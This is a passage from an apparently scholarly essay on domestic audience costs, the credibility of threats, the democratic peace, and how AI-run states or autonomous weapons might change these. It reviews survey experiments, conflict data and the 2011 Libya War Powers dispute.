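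Nobody has tried these proposals on anything like this scale. Patell and Guest doubt that Washington would accept the more drastic ones today. They are more optimistic about rivals who are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, because modest reassurance might be enough to stop those rivals from attacking.

Their more conventional proposals include strengthening the domestic audience. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would give legislators a chance to object. They warn that the wording would matter, because a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a quick attack by machines could have fallen outside it.

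### Who can check the software?

All these devices depend on the rival being able to check them. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other's steering wheel fly out of the car window, but software is much harder for a foreign government to verify. The state could show inspectors one program and run another, or change the program after they had gone home. It could also keep a secret override, which would let it appear committed while still being able to back down.

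According to Patell and Guest, a rival must believe both that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no others exist. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists continued verification and accounting for the chips in data centres among possible instalment costs, because a state that agreed to them would keep paying for them. But a rival could also learn how to build better AI from inspections thorough enough to reassure it.

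Threats can work despite much more doubt than promises can. With the payoffs used above, a target facing a nuclear threat should concede if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the machine is real and will fire. Suppose instead that a rival would lose 300 if a stronger state crushed it and 30 in a preventive war. It should attack unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that the stronger state will keep a promise not to crush it. Partly verified software might therefore be enough to make a threat work but not a promise.

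This also makes bluffing attractive. A state could falsely claim to have switched on a launch system and win the concession without risking an accident. If such claims became common, targets would have good reason to ignore them, because a government that gave way to every 1 per cent risk could never refuse anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could support its claim by testing the system, by telling the target privately, or by making a public statement that would incur audience costs if it proved false, although this last option depends on the audience that the machine was supposed to replace.

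### An AI-run state is not automatically bound

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a threat by a human dictator, and Patell and Guest write about the United States, so applying their arguments to an AI-run state is inference. A state run by machines would not necessarily be good at keeping its word. Dead Hand's sensors followed fixed rules, but an AI system that makes a state's main foreign-policy decisions has to be able to reconsider them. If it compared a loss of 10 from conceding with a loss of 1,000 from war, it could back down just as a human leader would. Researchers have begun to study how AI models behave at such moments in simulated crises.

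To tie its hands, such a state would need a separate device that the systems in charge could not alter. The states that most need this substitute for an audience would find it hardest to prove that they had one. In case 1, where voters can still remove the government, parliament could keep control of the device, and officials or journalists might expose a secret override. In case 2, the few engineers who knew about an override would work for a ruler who could watch them closely. In case 3, no human group could stop the AI systems from rewriting the device, and there might be nobody inside the state to tell foreigners about it.

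An AI-run state could in one respect be easier to read than a human government. It could let a rival test a copy of its AI system in a thousand simulated crises, which nobody can do with a president. If the rival trusted that the copy was genuine, it would learn how much it could demand without a war.

In the $100 example based on Fearon's 1995 article, state A risked war because it did not know its opponent's costs. If A could learn them by inspecting the opponent, it would demand $60 if the costs were low and $80 if they were high, and there would be no war. A's average result would rise from $62.50 to $70, while the opponent would still end up with $40 if its costs were low and $20 if they were high. Only A would gain from the inspection, so in this example an AI-run opponent would have no reason of its own to allow it.

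## Whether publics punish leaders who back down, and whether rivals expect it

The sceptics studied the records of real crises and found little sign that publics punish leaders for broken threats, or that rivals expect them to. Survey experiments, however, have produced plenty of evidence that people object when their own leader backs down. Much less is known about what people in the threatened country expect.

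### Letting chance decide who backs down

Many of these experiments follow a design that Tomz (2007) introduced in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* and that Li and Chen later used for China. In Tomz's American version, the control group reads that the president stayed out of a foreign war, and the other groups read that he escalated and then backed down. The United States ends up out of the war either way, so any difference in approval comes from what the president said or did beforehand.

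The penalty ranged from 16 points after a verbal threat to 32 when soldiers had died. This design avoids the selection problem because it randomly assigns who reads about a retreat. Tomz also varied the invader's strength and motives and the American interests at stake. Otherwise people might have assumed that a president who made a threat had more to lose, and judged him more harshly for that reason.

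The experiments cannot show that a real public would react as strongly. People read a few sentences and gave an opinion with nothing at stake, without hearing rival politicians argue over what the president should have done. The 32-point figure is also hard to interpret, since people may have been angry that soldiers died for nothing rather than that the president broke his word. But the basic result does not depend on American attitudes. Researchers who repeated experiments of this kind in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States found a penalty for backing down in all seven countries.

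Tomz's figures are a problem for Fearon's 1994 model, in which the penalty for backing down grows as a leader escalates before any fighting. Tomz found that adding a display of force to a verbal threat did not increase the penalty. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) tested whether a president could increase it with stronger words. In late 2006 they gave 10,400 Americans a story in which a foreign government masses troops on a smaller neighbour's border and later invades, and the United States never fights.

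| What the president said beforehand | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 40% | 25% |
| The United States would not tolerate the invasion | 25% | 46% |
| The American military would protect the smaller country | 16% | 61% |

The definite promise cost the president 24 points of approval and the looser one about 15. A leader can therefore raise the stakes by talking, as Fearon's model requires. The sceptics are right that a less specific threat is safer to abandon, but in this experiment it was far from free. (Saying that America "will not tolerate" an invasion is still a good deal firmer than Eisenhower's promise to respond at places of his own choosing.)

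### Is retreat worse than losing a war?

A threat binds a leader only if retreating would hurt the leader more than going to war, but Tomz had compared retreat only with staying out. In October 2008 Trager and Vavreck gave another 2,500 people a similar story with more possible endings, including two in which the United States fights for a year and loses 4,000 soldiers.

| What happened | Approve of the president's handling |
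|---|---|
| He stayed out | 35% |
| He promised protection and backed down | 24% |
| He promised protection, fought and failed to drive the invader out | 40% |
| He promised protection, fought and drove the invader out | 55% |

Once the president had made the promise, he did better by fighting a war he was certain to lose than by backing down. This is the best evidence so far for the binding effect. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, citizens would sometimes want to treat a leader more kindly for settling than for fighting. People did the opposite, at least in this story, which partly answers the doubt raised by the model.

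But presidents care about more than approval. Retreat leaves approval 16 points lower than a lost war does, so a president willing to lose those points to save 4,000 lives would still back down. People who have read one line about 4,000 deaths may also judge a lost war less harshly than people who have watched coffins come home for a year.

The size of the penalty is less certain than its direction. The penalty for breaking the promise to protect the smaller country was 24 points in the 2006 experiment and 11 in the 2008 one. Trager and Vavreck warn against comparing the two directly because they framed the stories slightly differently. If small differences in framing can matter that much, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the penalty for a broken threat in a real crisis.

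### What people are punishing

If a president makes a threat and then backs down, people might think less of him because he broke his word, because they disliked the threat itself, or because he looked incompetent. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish the inconsistency cost in Fearon's theory from a belligerence cost for threatening force at all. Tomz's comparison combines the two costs, because it compares this president with one who stays out and so has neither threatened anyone nor broken his word.

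The difference matters because a leader incurs a belligerence cost when he makes the threat, whatever he does next, so it gives him no extra reason to carry the threat out. In the one-threat game, an audience cost of 5 made an unresolved challenger fight, because it would lose only 4 by fighting. Suppose 2 of those 5 points were for making the threat. The challenger would already have lost them, so it would lose only 3 more by backing down, and it would back down. An experimenter who measured the total penalty as 5 would wrongly conclude that the threat was binding.

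How far this undermines a threat depends on who supports the leader. Hawks worry that inconsistency will harm the country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the harm belligerence does. Threats therefore bind a leader who depends on hawks more tightly than one who depends on doves, even if both would lose the same amount of approval by retreating.

Trager and Vavreck's results suggest that belligerence was not their respondents' main complaint. If it had been, a president who threatened war, fought and lost should have scored lower than one who stayed out. He scored 40 per cent and the one who stayed out scored 35, a difference small enough to be chance. But the scenario may have favoured him because he was defending a small country against an invader. People might judge a threat made for gain quite differently.

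*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (Nomikos and Sambanis, 2019) adds incompetence to the list and argues that earlier experiments mixed all three complaints together. A voter who cares about competence may not mind a leader backing down if carrying out the threat would have been foolish. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, applies this reasoning to President Trump's threats against North Korea. Most Americans would prefer not to fight a nuclear-armed country, so backing down would not make him look incompetent. North Korea's leaders would know this and so would not believe his threats.

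That prediction covers only one case and leaves open whether people would still mind the inconsistency. Competence alone also explains Trager and Vavreck's results poorly. A president hardly looks competent if 4,000 soldiers die and he achieves nothing, yet people preferred that outcome to a retreat. Some may have given the president credit for trying, but that is close to saying they wanted him to keep his word.

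If people dislike inconsistency for its own sake, that should make leaders' promises of restraint more believable, as well as their threats. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, argue that the public should then also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and later joins it. Takei's finding that audience costs make assurances more credible is consistent with this. A belligerence cost would also discourage a leader from breaking a promise of peace, but only because it would punish him for using force, whether or not he had promised not to.

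### Excuses and party loyalty

Leaders who back down usually explain themselves, but the explanation Trager and Vavreck tested did not reduce the penalty. In one version of their story, the president said that using force was not in America's interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic pressure to get the invader out.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that a similar excuse did work. Their experiment, run between the 2016 election and Trump's inauguration, varied whether the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Trump and Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

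The two results are hard to reconcile because the excuses were so similar. In Trager and Vavreck's story, the president promised that diplomacy would force the invader out, and people may have heard this as another empty threat. Evers and colleagues' use of real politicians could also matter. Either way, a rival cannot assume that a threat commits a leader if there is a fair chance that the public will accept his excuse for backing down. An excuse that works also reduces the informing effect, because a leader who expects to be forgiven has less reason not to bluff.

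Party loyalty seems to give leaders little protection. In the experiment by Evers and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty threat, and Trager and Vavreck also found that party had no effect on the basic penalty. Evers and colleagues cite a 2017 *Washington Post* article by Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald whose title suggests otherwise, "Trump's Supporters Don't Care about His Flip-Flops on Syria". But Trump had by then ordered air strikes on Syria after years of opposing them, and his supporters may forgive a move towards force more easily than a retreat.

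Party matters more once a president has to choose between war and staying out. In Trager and Vavreck's 2008 experiment, 53 per cent of people disapproved of a Republican president who fought and lost, but only 34 per cent disapproved of a Democrat who did the same. They argue that voters think Republicans are quicker to use force, and so suspect that a Republican who loses a war need not have fought it. Democrats get more benefit of the doubt than Republicans when they go to war, and less when they stay out.

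Independent voters showed the pattern most strongly. Of those who read about a president who stayed out, 65 per cent disapproved if he was a Democrat and 23 per cent if he was a Republican. These figures come from only 47 people, so they are imprecise. But if the general pattern is right, a Democratic president can gain by fighting even if he has promised nothing. A Democrat criticised by Republicans in Congress had 51 per cent approval if he fought and lost, and 33 per cent if he stayed out.

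An opposition party's stance did not measurably change how much a stronger promise raised the penalty for retreat. This is weak evidence against one implication of Schultz's theory, that a leader who lacks the opposition's support should suffer more for backing down. It does not affect his main argument, that foreign governments learn from what the opposition says.

### From disapproval to losing office

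Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, treats attitudes, expectations and institutions as separate foundations of audience costs. The experiments described so far measure attitudes, and people who tell a pollster that they disapprove have not yet punished the leader. For a threat to become more credible, their disapproval must also affect the leader through some institution, such as an election, and the leader must expect it to.

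Some evidence suggests that leaders look ahead to elections. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended that President Nixon delay the withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 vote. This is evidence that they feared voters' judgement, but it also shows how a leader with some control over timing can avoid that judgement, by putting off an embarrassing retreat until after the election.

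Data on how long leaders stay in office fit the experiments badly. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2004, according to Trager and Vavreck, that democratic leaders lasted no longer in office after winning a war than after losing one, and no longer after obtaining a concession than after fighting or staying out. If voters hardly distinguish between victory and defeat when deciding whether to keep a leader, it would be odd for them to remove one over a broken threat.

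The selection problem affects these records too. Foreign policy may also matter little at most elections, as seems to have been the case in 1980 despite the hostage crisis. A fall of 11 or 24 points in approval for how a president handled one crisis could then have almost no effect on his share of the vote. Even that small effect might decide a close election, and many leaders would not want to risk it.

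### What people in the target country expect

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed Tomz's design to test whether people in a threatened country expect the penalty. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2035, in which Country A wants the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring country. In half the stories, A's leader threatens to remove the base by force. The United States says it will keep the base, and A does nothing. A is a democracy in some versions and a dictatorship in others.

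Before learning how the crisis ended, people said whether A was likely to attack if the base stayed. Afterwards, they said whether they thought A's public would approve of its leader.

| Effect of making the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought an attack likely | Up 21.8 points | Up 23.7 points |
| Share who thought A's people would approve after the retreat | Down 27.1 points | Down 30.0 points |

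The Americans expected foreigners to object to an empty threat, much as Americans do themselves. They also took the threat seriously. Whether country A was a democracy made no clear difference to either answer. The margin of error on that comparison is about 10 points, so a modest democratic advantage could have gone unnoticed, but the results show no sign of one.

In an earlier study, from 2021, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues went further against the idea of a democratic advantage, reporting that Americans thought democracies *more* likely than dictatorships to back down. Takei and colleagues note that most of the findings from the American public also held for decision-makers from the Israeli parliament. Both studies fit Downes and Sechser's results.

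Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands by raising domestic audience costs. Their evidence does not quite support this, because they asked whether A's people would disapprove, not whether those people could do anything about it. An American could easily believe that a dictator's subjects would be ashamed of him but that he would stay in power. In that case the dictator would have faced no audience cost in Fearon's sense.

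The experiment also does not show that people believed the threat because they expected A's public to punish a retreat. Both answers changed when A made a threat, but people may have believed the threat for other reasons. They might have thought that A was worried about its reputation abroad, or that a country which threatens an American base must care a great deal about it. In the one-threat game, a challenger that has nothing to lose by bluffing gains no credibility by making a threat, but ordinary people may be more trusting than the target in that game.

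The survey questions may also have created some of the expectation they measured, because people who are asked what Country A's public thinks of its leader have to consider it, and may answer by imagining how Americans would react. Nobody asked Khrushchev that question in 1962, and he seems not to have considered it himself. Takei and colleagues cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals. They also cite an experiment by Kai Quek in which determined players were more likely to incur a sunk cost, but the other players did not find their threats any more credible. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can understand audience costs when prompted, but weaker evidence that governments use them to judge threats.

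These experiments all concern human leaders, but by inference the gap between disapproval and punishment also matters for AI-run states. If foreigners judge a threat by whether the state's people would be ashamed of a retreat, a state run by AI systems that nobody could remove (case 3) might keep much of the credibility it should lose under Fearon's theory, because its people could still be proud, angry and easy to poll. But if foreigners judge a threat by whether anyone would lose power for backing down, the people's feelings would not make the threat more credible. Takei and colleagues' finding about dictatorships is compatible with both possibilities.

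Where voters could still remove the government (case 1), ministers could excuse a retreat in a new way, by saying that the AI system had recommended it after reassessing the crisis. Voters who accept that a retreat was "in America's interest" might accept this too, or they might be angrier with ministers for letting a machine make threats on the country's behalf. Experiments in which a president decides both to make the threat and to back down can't show which reaction to expect.

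### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An audience cost is what a leader loses by making a threat and publicly backing down, compared with never having made it. When polls are used to measure this after a real threat, their timing matters. Suppose 45 per cent of people approve of a president before he threatens another country, 50 per cent approve after the threat, and 45 per cent approve once he has dropped it. The last two polls suggest a penalty of 5 points, but the audience cost may be zero, because the threat had only raised his approval temporarily.

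Even the first poll is an imperfect baseline. The crisis may have changed opinion, and a president who had ignored it might have fallen to 40 per cent. Economic news can also move approval by a few points in the same weeks. And the president chose to withdraw the threat, perhaps because his pollsters had told him that he would lose little support. A single case in which approval held steady would therefore be weak evidence against Fearon. The evidence would be much stronger if several leaders withdrew clear threats, with weak excuses and elections close ahead, and none of them lost support.

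Pollsters could learn more by combining the two methods. As soon as a leader backed down, they could remind a random half of their respondents what he had threatened, then ask everyone whether they approved of the outcome. If people minded the broken threat, the reminded half should approve less. This would separate anger at a broken threat from anger at a weak policy, which the sceptics' cases could not do. It would understate the penalty, though, since many in the other half would remember the threat anyway.

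No experiment on how rivals judge threats has varied only the public's power to remove the leader. In such an experiment, foreign-ministry officials, or people with similar experience, would read the same threat from the same country, whose people would be equally ashamed of a retreat in every version. In half the versions the public could remove the leader within months, and in the other half nobody could. Fearon's theory predicts that officials would find the threat more believable when the leader could lose office. If they found it equally believable either way, a state would lose little credibility by losing its domestic audience.

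Officials might still reason differently in a survey than at work, so the answer would need support from the archives. The most useful documents would be assessments a government wrote during a crisis, before deciding whether to give way. Fearon's defenders need several in which officials argued that a foreign leader could no longer retreat because of what he had told his own people, and evidence that this argument changed the decision.

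## Whether accountability to the public keeps democracies at peace

A public might keep its government out of wars even if it does not make its leader's threats more credible. A leader who expects voters to punish him for a bad war has a reason not to start one. This is one explanation of the democratic peace, and it could not hold in a state whose public cannot punish anyone. Rival explanations rely on trade, shared norms or the balance of power, all of which might still be present in such a state.

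### Rarely with each other, often with everyone else

The American criminologist Dean Babst made the first statistical case for the democratic peace in 1964. He examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments, according to *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab.

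The usual view is that democracies rarely fight each other but are not much more peaceful overall. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes. Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, looked at a standard list of 108 colonial and imperial wars from 1815 to 1975. Only a handful of liberal democracies existed in that period, but they took part in 66 of the wars, and in half of those 66 they were attacking people who had been independent.

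Early critics thought the apparent absence of wars between democracies could be luck, because both democracies and wars used to be rare. Suppose both governments were democratic in 5 per cent of the pairs of states that could have fought. If regime type made no difference and each war were independent of the others, the chance of finding no democratic pair would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, among 40 wars, but only 0.6 per cent among 100. The result also depends on what counts as a democracy and as a war, for which the usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. For example, India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999.

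Some hidden factor might make countries both democratic and peaceful. This is a better objection than luck, which is no longer a good explanation for the peace between democracies. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that to explain away this peace, such a factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. If 2 per cent of other pairs had it, 94 per cent of democratic pairs would need it. They consider the link between democracy and peace at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

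This is strong evidence that something about democracy matters, but it doesn't show which part. Elections, a free press, courts and open markets tend to come together, and only some of them involve a public that can punish its leader.

### Would the people who pay for a war refuse it?

The oldest explanation comes from Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. Kant argued that citizens would hesitate to start a war they would have to fight and pay for themselves, whereas a king would lose little by starting one.

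Taken alone, this argument predicts too much peace. Voters should dislike the costs of war whoever the enemy is, so democracies should fight less with everybody. Rosato makes this point, and Kinsella (2005) replied in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace* that Rosato had missed the theory's focus on pairs of states. Two reluctant governments can both expect the other to negotiate, while a dictator may try to exploit a democracy's reluctance and so provoke a war. The reply works for some wars but not for the imperial ones. Nobody had tried to exploit British or French reluctance to fight when Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1838 to create a buffer against Russia, or when France invaded Tunisia in 1881 because it feared that Italy would take it first.

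Rosato also doubts that most voters suffer much from war. Outside the two world wars, democracies lost more than one person in 1,000 in only 6 per cent of their wars, and fewer than one in 10,000 in 60 per cent. Many democracies now rely on volunteer soldiers, whose families are less likely to protest than those of conscripts. Nationalism can also make people willing to accept losses, and elected leaders are well placed to encourage it.

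How a country recruits its soldiers can matter as much as how many of them die. Imagine a war that would kill one citizen in 10,000, and suppose victory is worth $60 to each citizen and avoiding death is worth $1 million. If a lottery chose the soldiers from the whole population, everyone would expect to lose $100 and would oppose the war. If the soldiers all came from 1 per cent of the population, that 1 per cent would expect to lose $10,000 each, and the other 99 per cent would vote for the war. The number of deaths would be the same. (Real voters also care about deaths outside their own family, which makes the contrast less stark.)

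Accountability can still restrain leaders if they expect to lose office after a bad war. Rosato tested this with data on what happened to leaders at home, leaving out those removed by foreign powers. He counted a war as costly if it killed at least one person in 2,000.

| What happened to the leader at home | Democrats | Autocrats |
|---|---|---|
| Lost office after a defeat | 3 of 4 | 31 of 89 (35%) |
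| Exiled, imprisoned or killed after a defeat | None of 4 | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| Lost office after a costly war | 4 of 15 (27%) | 27 of 77 (35%) |
| Exiled, imprisoned or killed after a costly war | 1 of 15 (7%) | 21 of 77 (27%) |

Rosato concludes that democratic leaders are no more accountable than autocrats, who risk their freedom or their lives as well as their jobs. But the evidence includes only four democratic leaders whose countries were defeated, too few to tell us much. Three of the four lost office. Even if democrats lost office after a defeat only as often as autocrats did, three or more out of four would do so by chance about one time in eight. One of the three, Robert Menzies of Australia, resigned in his seventies, early in the Vietnam War and years before the defeat.

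Accountability may explain why democracies have suffered so few defeats. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, accuse Rosato of ignoring selection bias and of using examples that support the theories he attacks. Rosato reports that democracies suffered high costs in 34 per cent of cases and autocracies in 42 per cent, which implies about 44 democratic cases and 183 autocratic ones. On this rough estimate, democracies lost about 9 per cent of the time and autocracies nearly half the time. Democratic leaders may be more careful about which wars they fight, although democracies have also tended to be rich and to have strong allies.

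Rosato answers that careful leaders should fight fewer wars, and fewer costly ones, since few wars are sure to succeed. He also cites Michael Desch, who found that democracy had one of the smallest effects of any factor on whether a state would start a war and win it. The first objection is not decisive, because a powerful country with many weak neighbours can be careful and still fight many wars.

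### Leaders who need many supporters

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith built a theory around this kind of caution in 1999. In their selectorate model, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator may need only a few generals and relatives, while an elected leader needs about half the voters. Leaders keep their supporters loyal with private rewards, such as money and jobs, and with policies that benefit everyone, including victory in war.

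In a simplified version with invented numbers, a thousand people have a say, and the government has 100 units to spend. It can put 40 of them into a war, which raises the chance of victory from 50 to 80 per cent, or give them to its supporters. Victory is worth 10 to each person, so the extra effort is worth 3 to each. A dictator with 10 supporters would have to take 4 from each to pay for it, so they would rather keep the money. An elected leader with 500 supporters would take only 0.08 from each, so they would want the extra effort.

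Defeat also threatens the elected leader more than the dictator. If the dictator shares all 100 units among his 10 supporters, each gets 10. A new dictator could pick any 10 people out of 1,000, so a supporter who helped to overthrow the old one would have only a 1 per cent chance of keeping his place, worth 0.1 units. He will therefore stay loyal even if defeat reduces his share by almost 9.9. The elected leader's supporters get 0.2 each and have an even chance of being in the next majority, worth 0.1, so they would drop him if defeat reduced their share by just over 0.1.

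Elected leaders therefore avoid wars they might lose and try hard in those they fight. Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and that each democracy puts in 80 units of effort and each dictatorship 20. A democracy has an 80 per cent chance against a dictatorship but only an even chance against another democracy. If democratic leaders won't fight with less than a 75 per cent chance of winning, two democracies will settle their disputes by negotiation. Two dictators also face even odds, but they could stay in power after a defeat and so may take the risk.

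The model works even if voters dislike only losing wars. It therefore explains Europe's colonial wars, which were mostly against much weaker opponents, better than Kant's argument does. It also implies that small democracies have little protection from large ones. In the model, a democracy with four times the resources of another would have an 80 per cent chance of beating it, although the weaker side would probably give way first. Rosato counts eight covert American interventions against democracies between 1950 and 1990, which fits this prediction. But Washington may have kept them covert because it expected the American public to object, in which case the public had some influence.

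The weak point in the accountability argument is its assumption that voters remove leaders who lose wars. Rosato's four cases can't settle whether they do, but Chiozza and Goemans found that democratic leaders lasted no longer in office after victory than after defeat, which counts against the assumption.

Better evidence comes from term limits, which take away a leader's chance of re-election but leave the rest of a democracy in place. In a 2014 study of conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001, Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi found that pairs of democracies were generally less likely to clash than other pairs, but that this was not true of democracies whose leaders faced binding term limits. We would expect this pattern if fear of losing office keeps the peace. However, countries with term limits differ from others in many ways, since most have presidents and many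 are in the Americas. A departing president's party also still has to face the voters. Even so, the study comes closer to isolating the effect of the public's power to punish leaders than anything in the older debate.

Fearon's signalling theory also relies on that power, which should make democracies' threats credible and so help two democracies avoid misjudging each other. This explanation of the democratic peace is doubtful, given the finding that democracies' threats succeed no more often than other states' threats. Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), whose work the Stanford review describes, instead emphasise political competition. A leader with a strong opposition hesitates to attack a democracy because such a war is harder to justify and easier for opponents to criticise.

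### Norms, trade and power

Other explanations depend less on punishment. Bruce Russett argued in 1993 that democratic politicians are used to settling disputes by compromise and do the same with other democracies. John Owen added in 1994 that liberals trust states they see as liberal, and that citizens hold back a leader who wants to fight one. Owen's explanation therefore still depends on a public, or at least an elite, that can restrain the leader.

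Rosato thinks the colonial record shows that democracies do not reliably apply their norms abroad. He also uses Owen's own cases to show how hard it is to predict whom liberals will trust. In six of ten crises between the United States and another country from 1794 to 1898, the main American parties disagreed about whether the other country was liberal. In another three, the parties were divided internally. They agreed only about Spain in 1896–98, and the United States then went to war with it. Ido Oren's study of Germany raises the possibility that Americans stopped calling it democratic because relations were getting worse. If so, the change in how they described Germany cannot explain why relations worsened.

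Slantchev and colleagues object that Rosato treats theories about probabilities as if they were laws. A norm may make war less likely without preventing every war, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely even though most smokers never get it. This objection is fair, but it doesn't answer Rosato's complaint about labels. If scholars decide which states counted as liberal only after seeing which ones fought, their theory will fit any record.

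Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism produced the peace that scholars had credited to democracy. In rich countries, he reasoned, wealth consists largely of skills, firms and financial assets, which an invader cannot easily seize. Open financial markets also give governments ways to settle disputes without force. A government that threatens war may see investors leave, and its willingness to accept this gives its rival some evidence of its resolve, without any need for voters to punish leaders. Work by Katja Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that a state's other trading partners matter too, because states that trade with many countries have less reason to fight.

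Imai and Lo's result is a problem for Gartzke, since they say that explaining away the democratic peace would require a far more powerful factor than those already proposed. The result does not show that trade is unimportant. If democracies adopt open markets because voters or firms demand them, and those markets then keep the peace, both sides are partly right, and removing the public's influence might end the peace only slowly.

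A third group of scholars attributes peace between democracies to power and interest. Christopher Layne studied several crises in which democracies almost fought each other, including the Trent affair of 1861, when an American warship stopped a British mail steamer and seized two Confederate envoys. He found little sign that either side held back because the other was a democracy. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa suggested that democracies were at peace during the Cold War because they shared an enemy.

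The Cold War argument looked stronger in the 1990s than it does now, because the big democracies have not started fighting each other since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the data behind several statistical challenges and found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as democracies became a larger share of all states after 1816. American power could still explain some of this peace, because most of the strongest democracies are allies of the United States.

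### When voters bear less of the cost

If Kant was right that citizens hesitate to go to war because they bear its burdens, voters should be more willing to support a war that endangers fewer of them. Governments have already put fewer citizens in danger by ending conscription and fighting from the air, so this prediction can be partly tested.

Evidence on casualties gives the idea some support. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by a similar amount each time casualties rose tenfold, so each early death reduced support far more than a later one. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler used polling on the Iraq war to argue that Americans would tolerate deaths if they expected to win. Both findings are compatible with the selectorate model, in which supporters mind failure most.

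Conscription has a clearer effect. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky reported in 2011 that Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve a draft, and that self-interest explained much of the difference. This is consistent with the lottery calculation above, although the survey measured support for a hypothetical war rather than a government's decision to start one.

Drones take the change further by removing the pilot. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested in a series of experiments whether drones raise Americans' support for using force, and reported important but uneven effects. Much depends on what the drones replace. A drone that replaces an infantry battalion saves many lives, but one that replaces a bomber flying above the reach of enemy missiles saves very few, and voters may see little difference between the two aircraft.

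In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to have a larger effect because they could replace soldiers on the ground. A strong state would face less anger at home for invading a weak one, and evenly matched states might start small clashes that then escalate. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They think better machines make the problem worse because a war is easier to begin when it needs fewer soldiers.

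Robots could then increase total deaths even if they reduced deaths in each war. If a typical invasion killed 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 4,000 other people, and robots saved 900 of those soldiers, the deaths per invasion would fall from 5,000 to 4,100. Total deaths would still rise if the number of invasions increased by more than 22 per cent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate how many extra wars there would be, and they support their case with argument and analogy instead of an experiment. They propose requiring a significant number of humans on the battlefield, which would deliberately keep some of the attacker's own people at risk.

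Public support for using autonomous weapons depends partly on what people are told about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The most recent evidence is *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (February 2026), in which Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about this risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three. The experiment measured support for using these weapons, so it does not show whether having them would make people more willing to go to war.

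### Libya and the word "hostilities"

In 2011 the American government argued that a military operation could put Americans in so little danger that the War Powers Resolution did not apply to it. That 1973 law tells presidents to end American involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves it. President Obama reported to Congress in March that American forces had begun air strikes against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. The 60 days ran out in May without a vote to approve the operation.

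In June 2011 the Obama administration said it did not need congressional authorization to continue the military operation in Libya. NATO allies were flying most of the strike missions, while the United States supplied fuel and intelligence and carried out some strikes, including with drones. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told senators that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. He argued that the mission was limited, that there were no ground troops, and that American forces had suffered no casualties and were in little danger of any. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon reportedly disagreed.

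Congress could have enforced its own reading of the law. The House of Representatives voted against authorising the operation in Libya, but on the same day it rejected a bill to restrict the operation's funding. The bombing continued until Gaddafi's death in October.

The lawyers' argument matters more here than the drones. They measured hostilities largely by the danger to American forces, so their argument would cover a much larger war if machines did all the fighting. But Libya is weak evidence that drones in particular loosened the constraint. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly with crewed aircraft, without losing an American in combat. He too passed the 60-day limit without a vote to authorise the war, and his lawyers argued that Congress had approved the war by funding it. Both presidents remained answerable to voters, who seem to have cared little about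 the legal question.

### Why robots might prolong small wars

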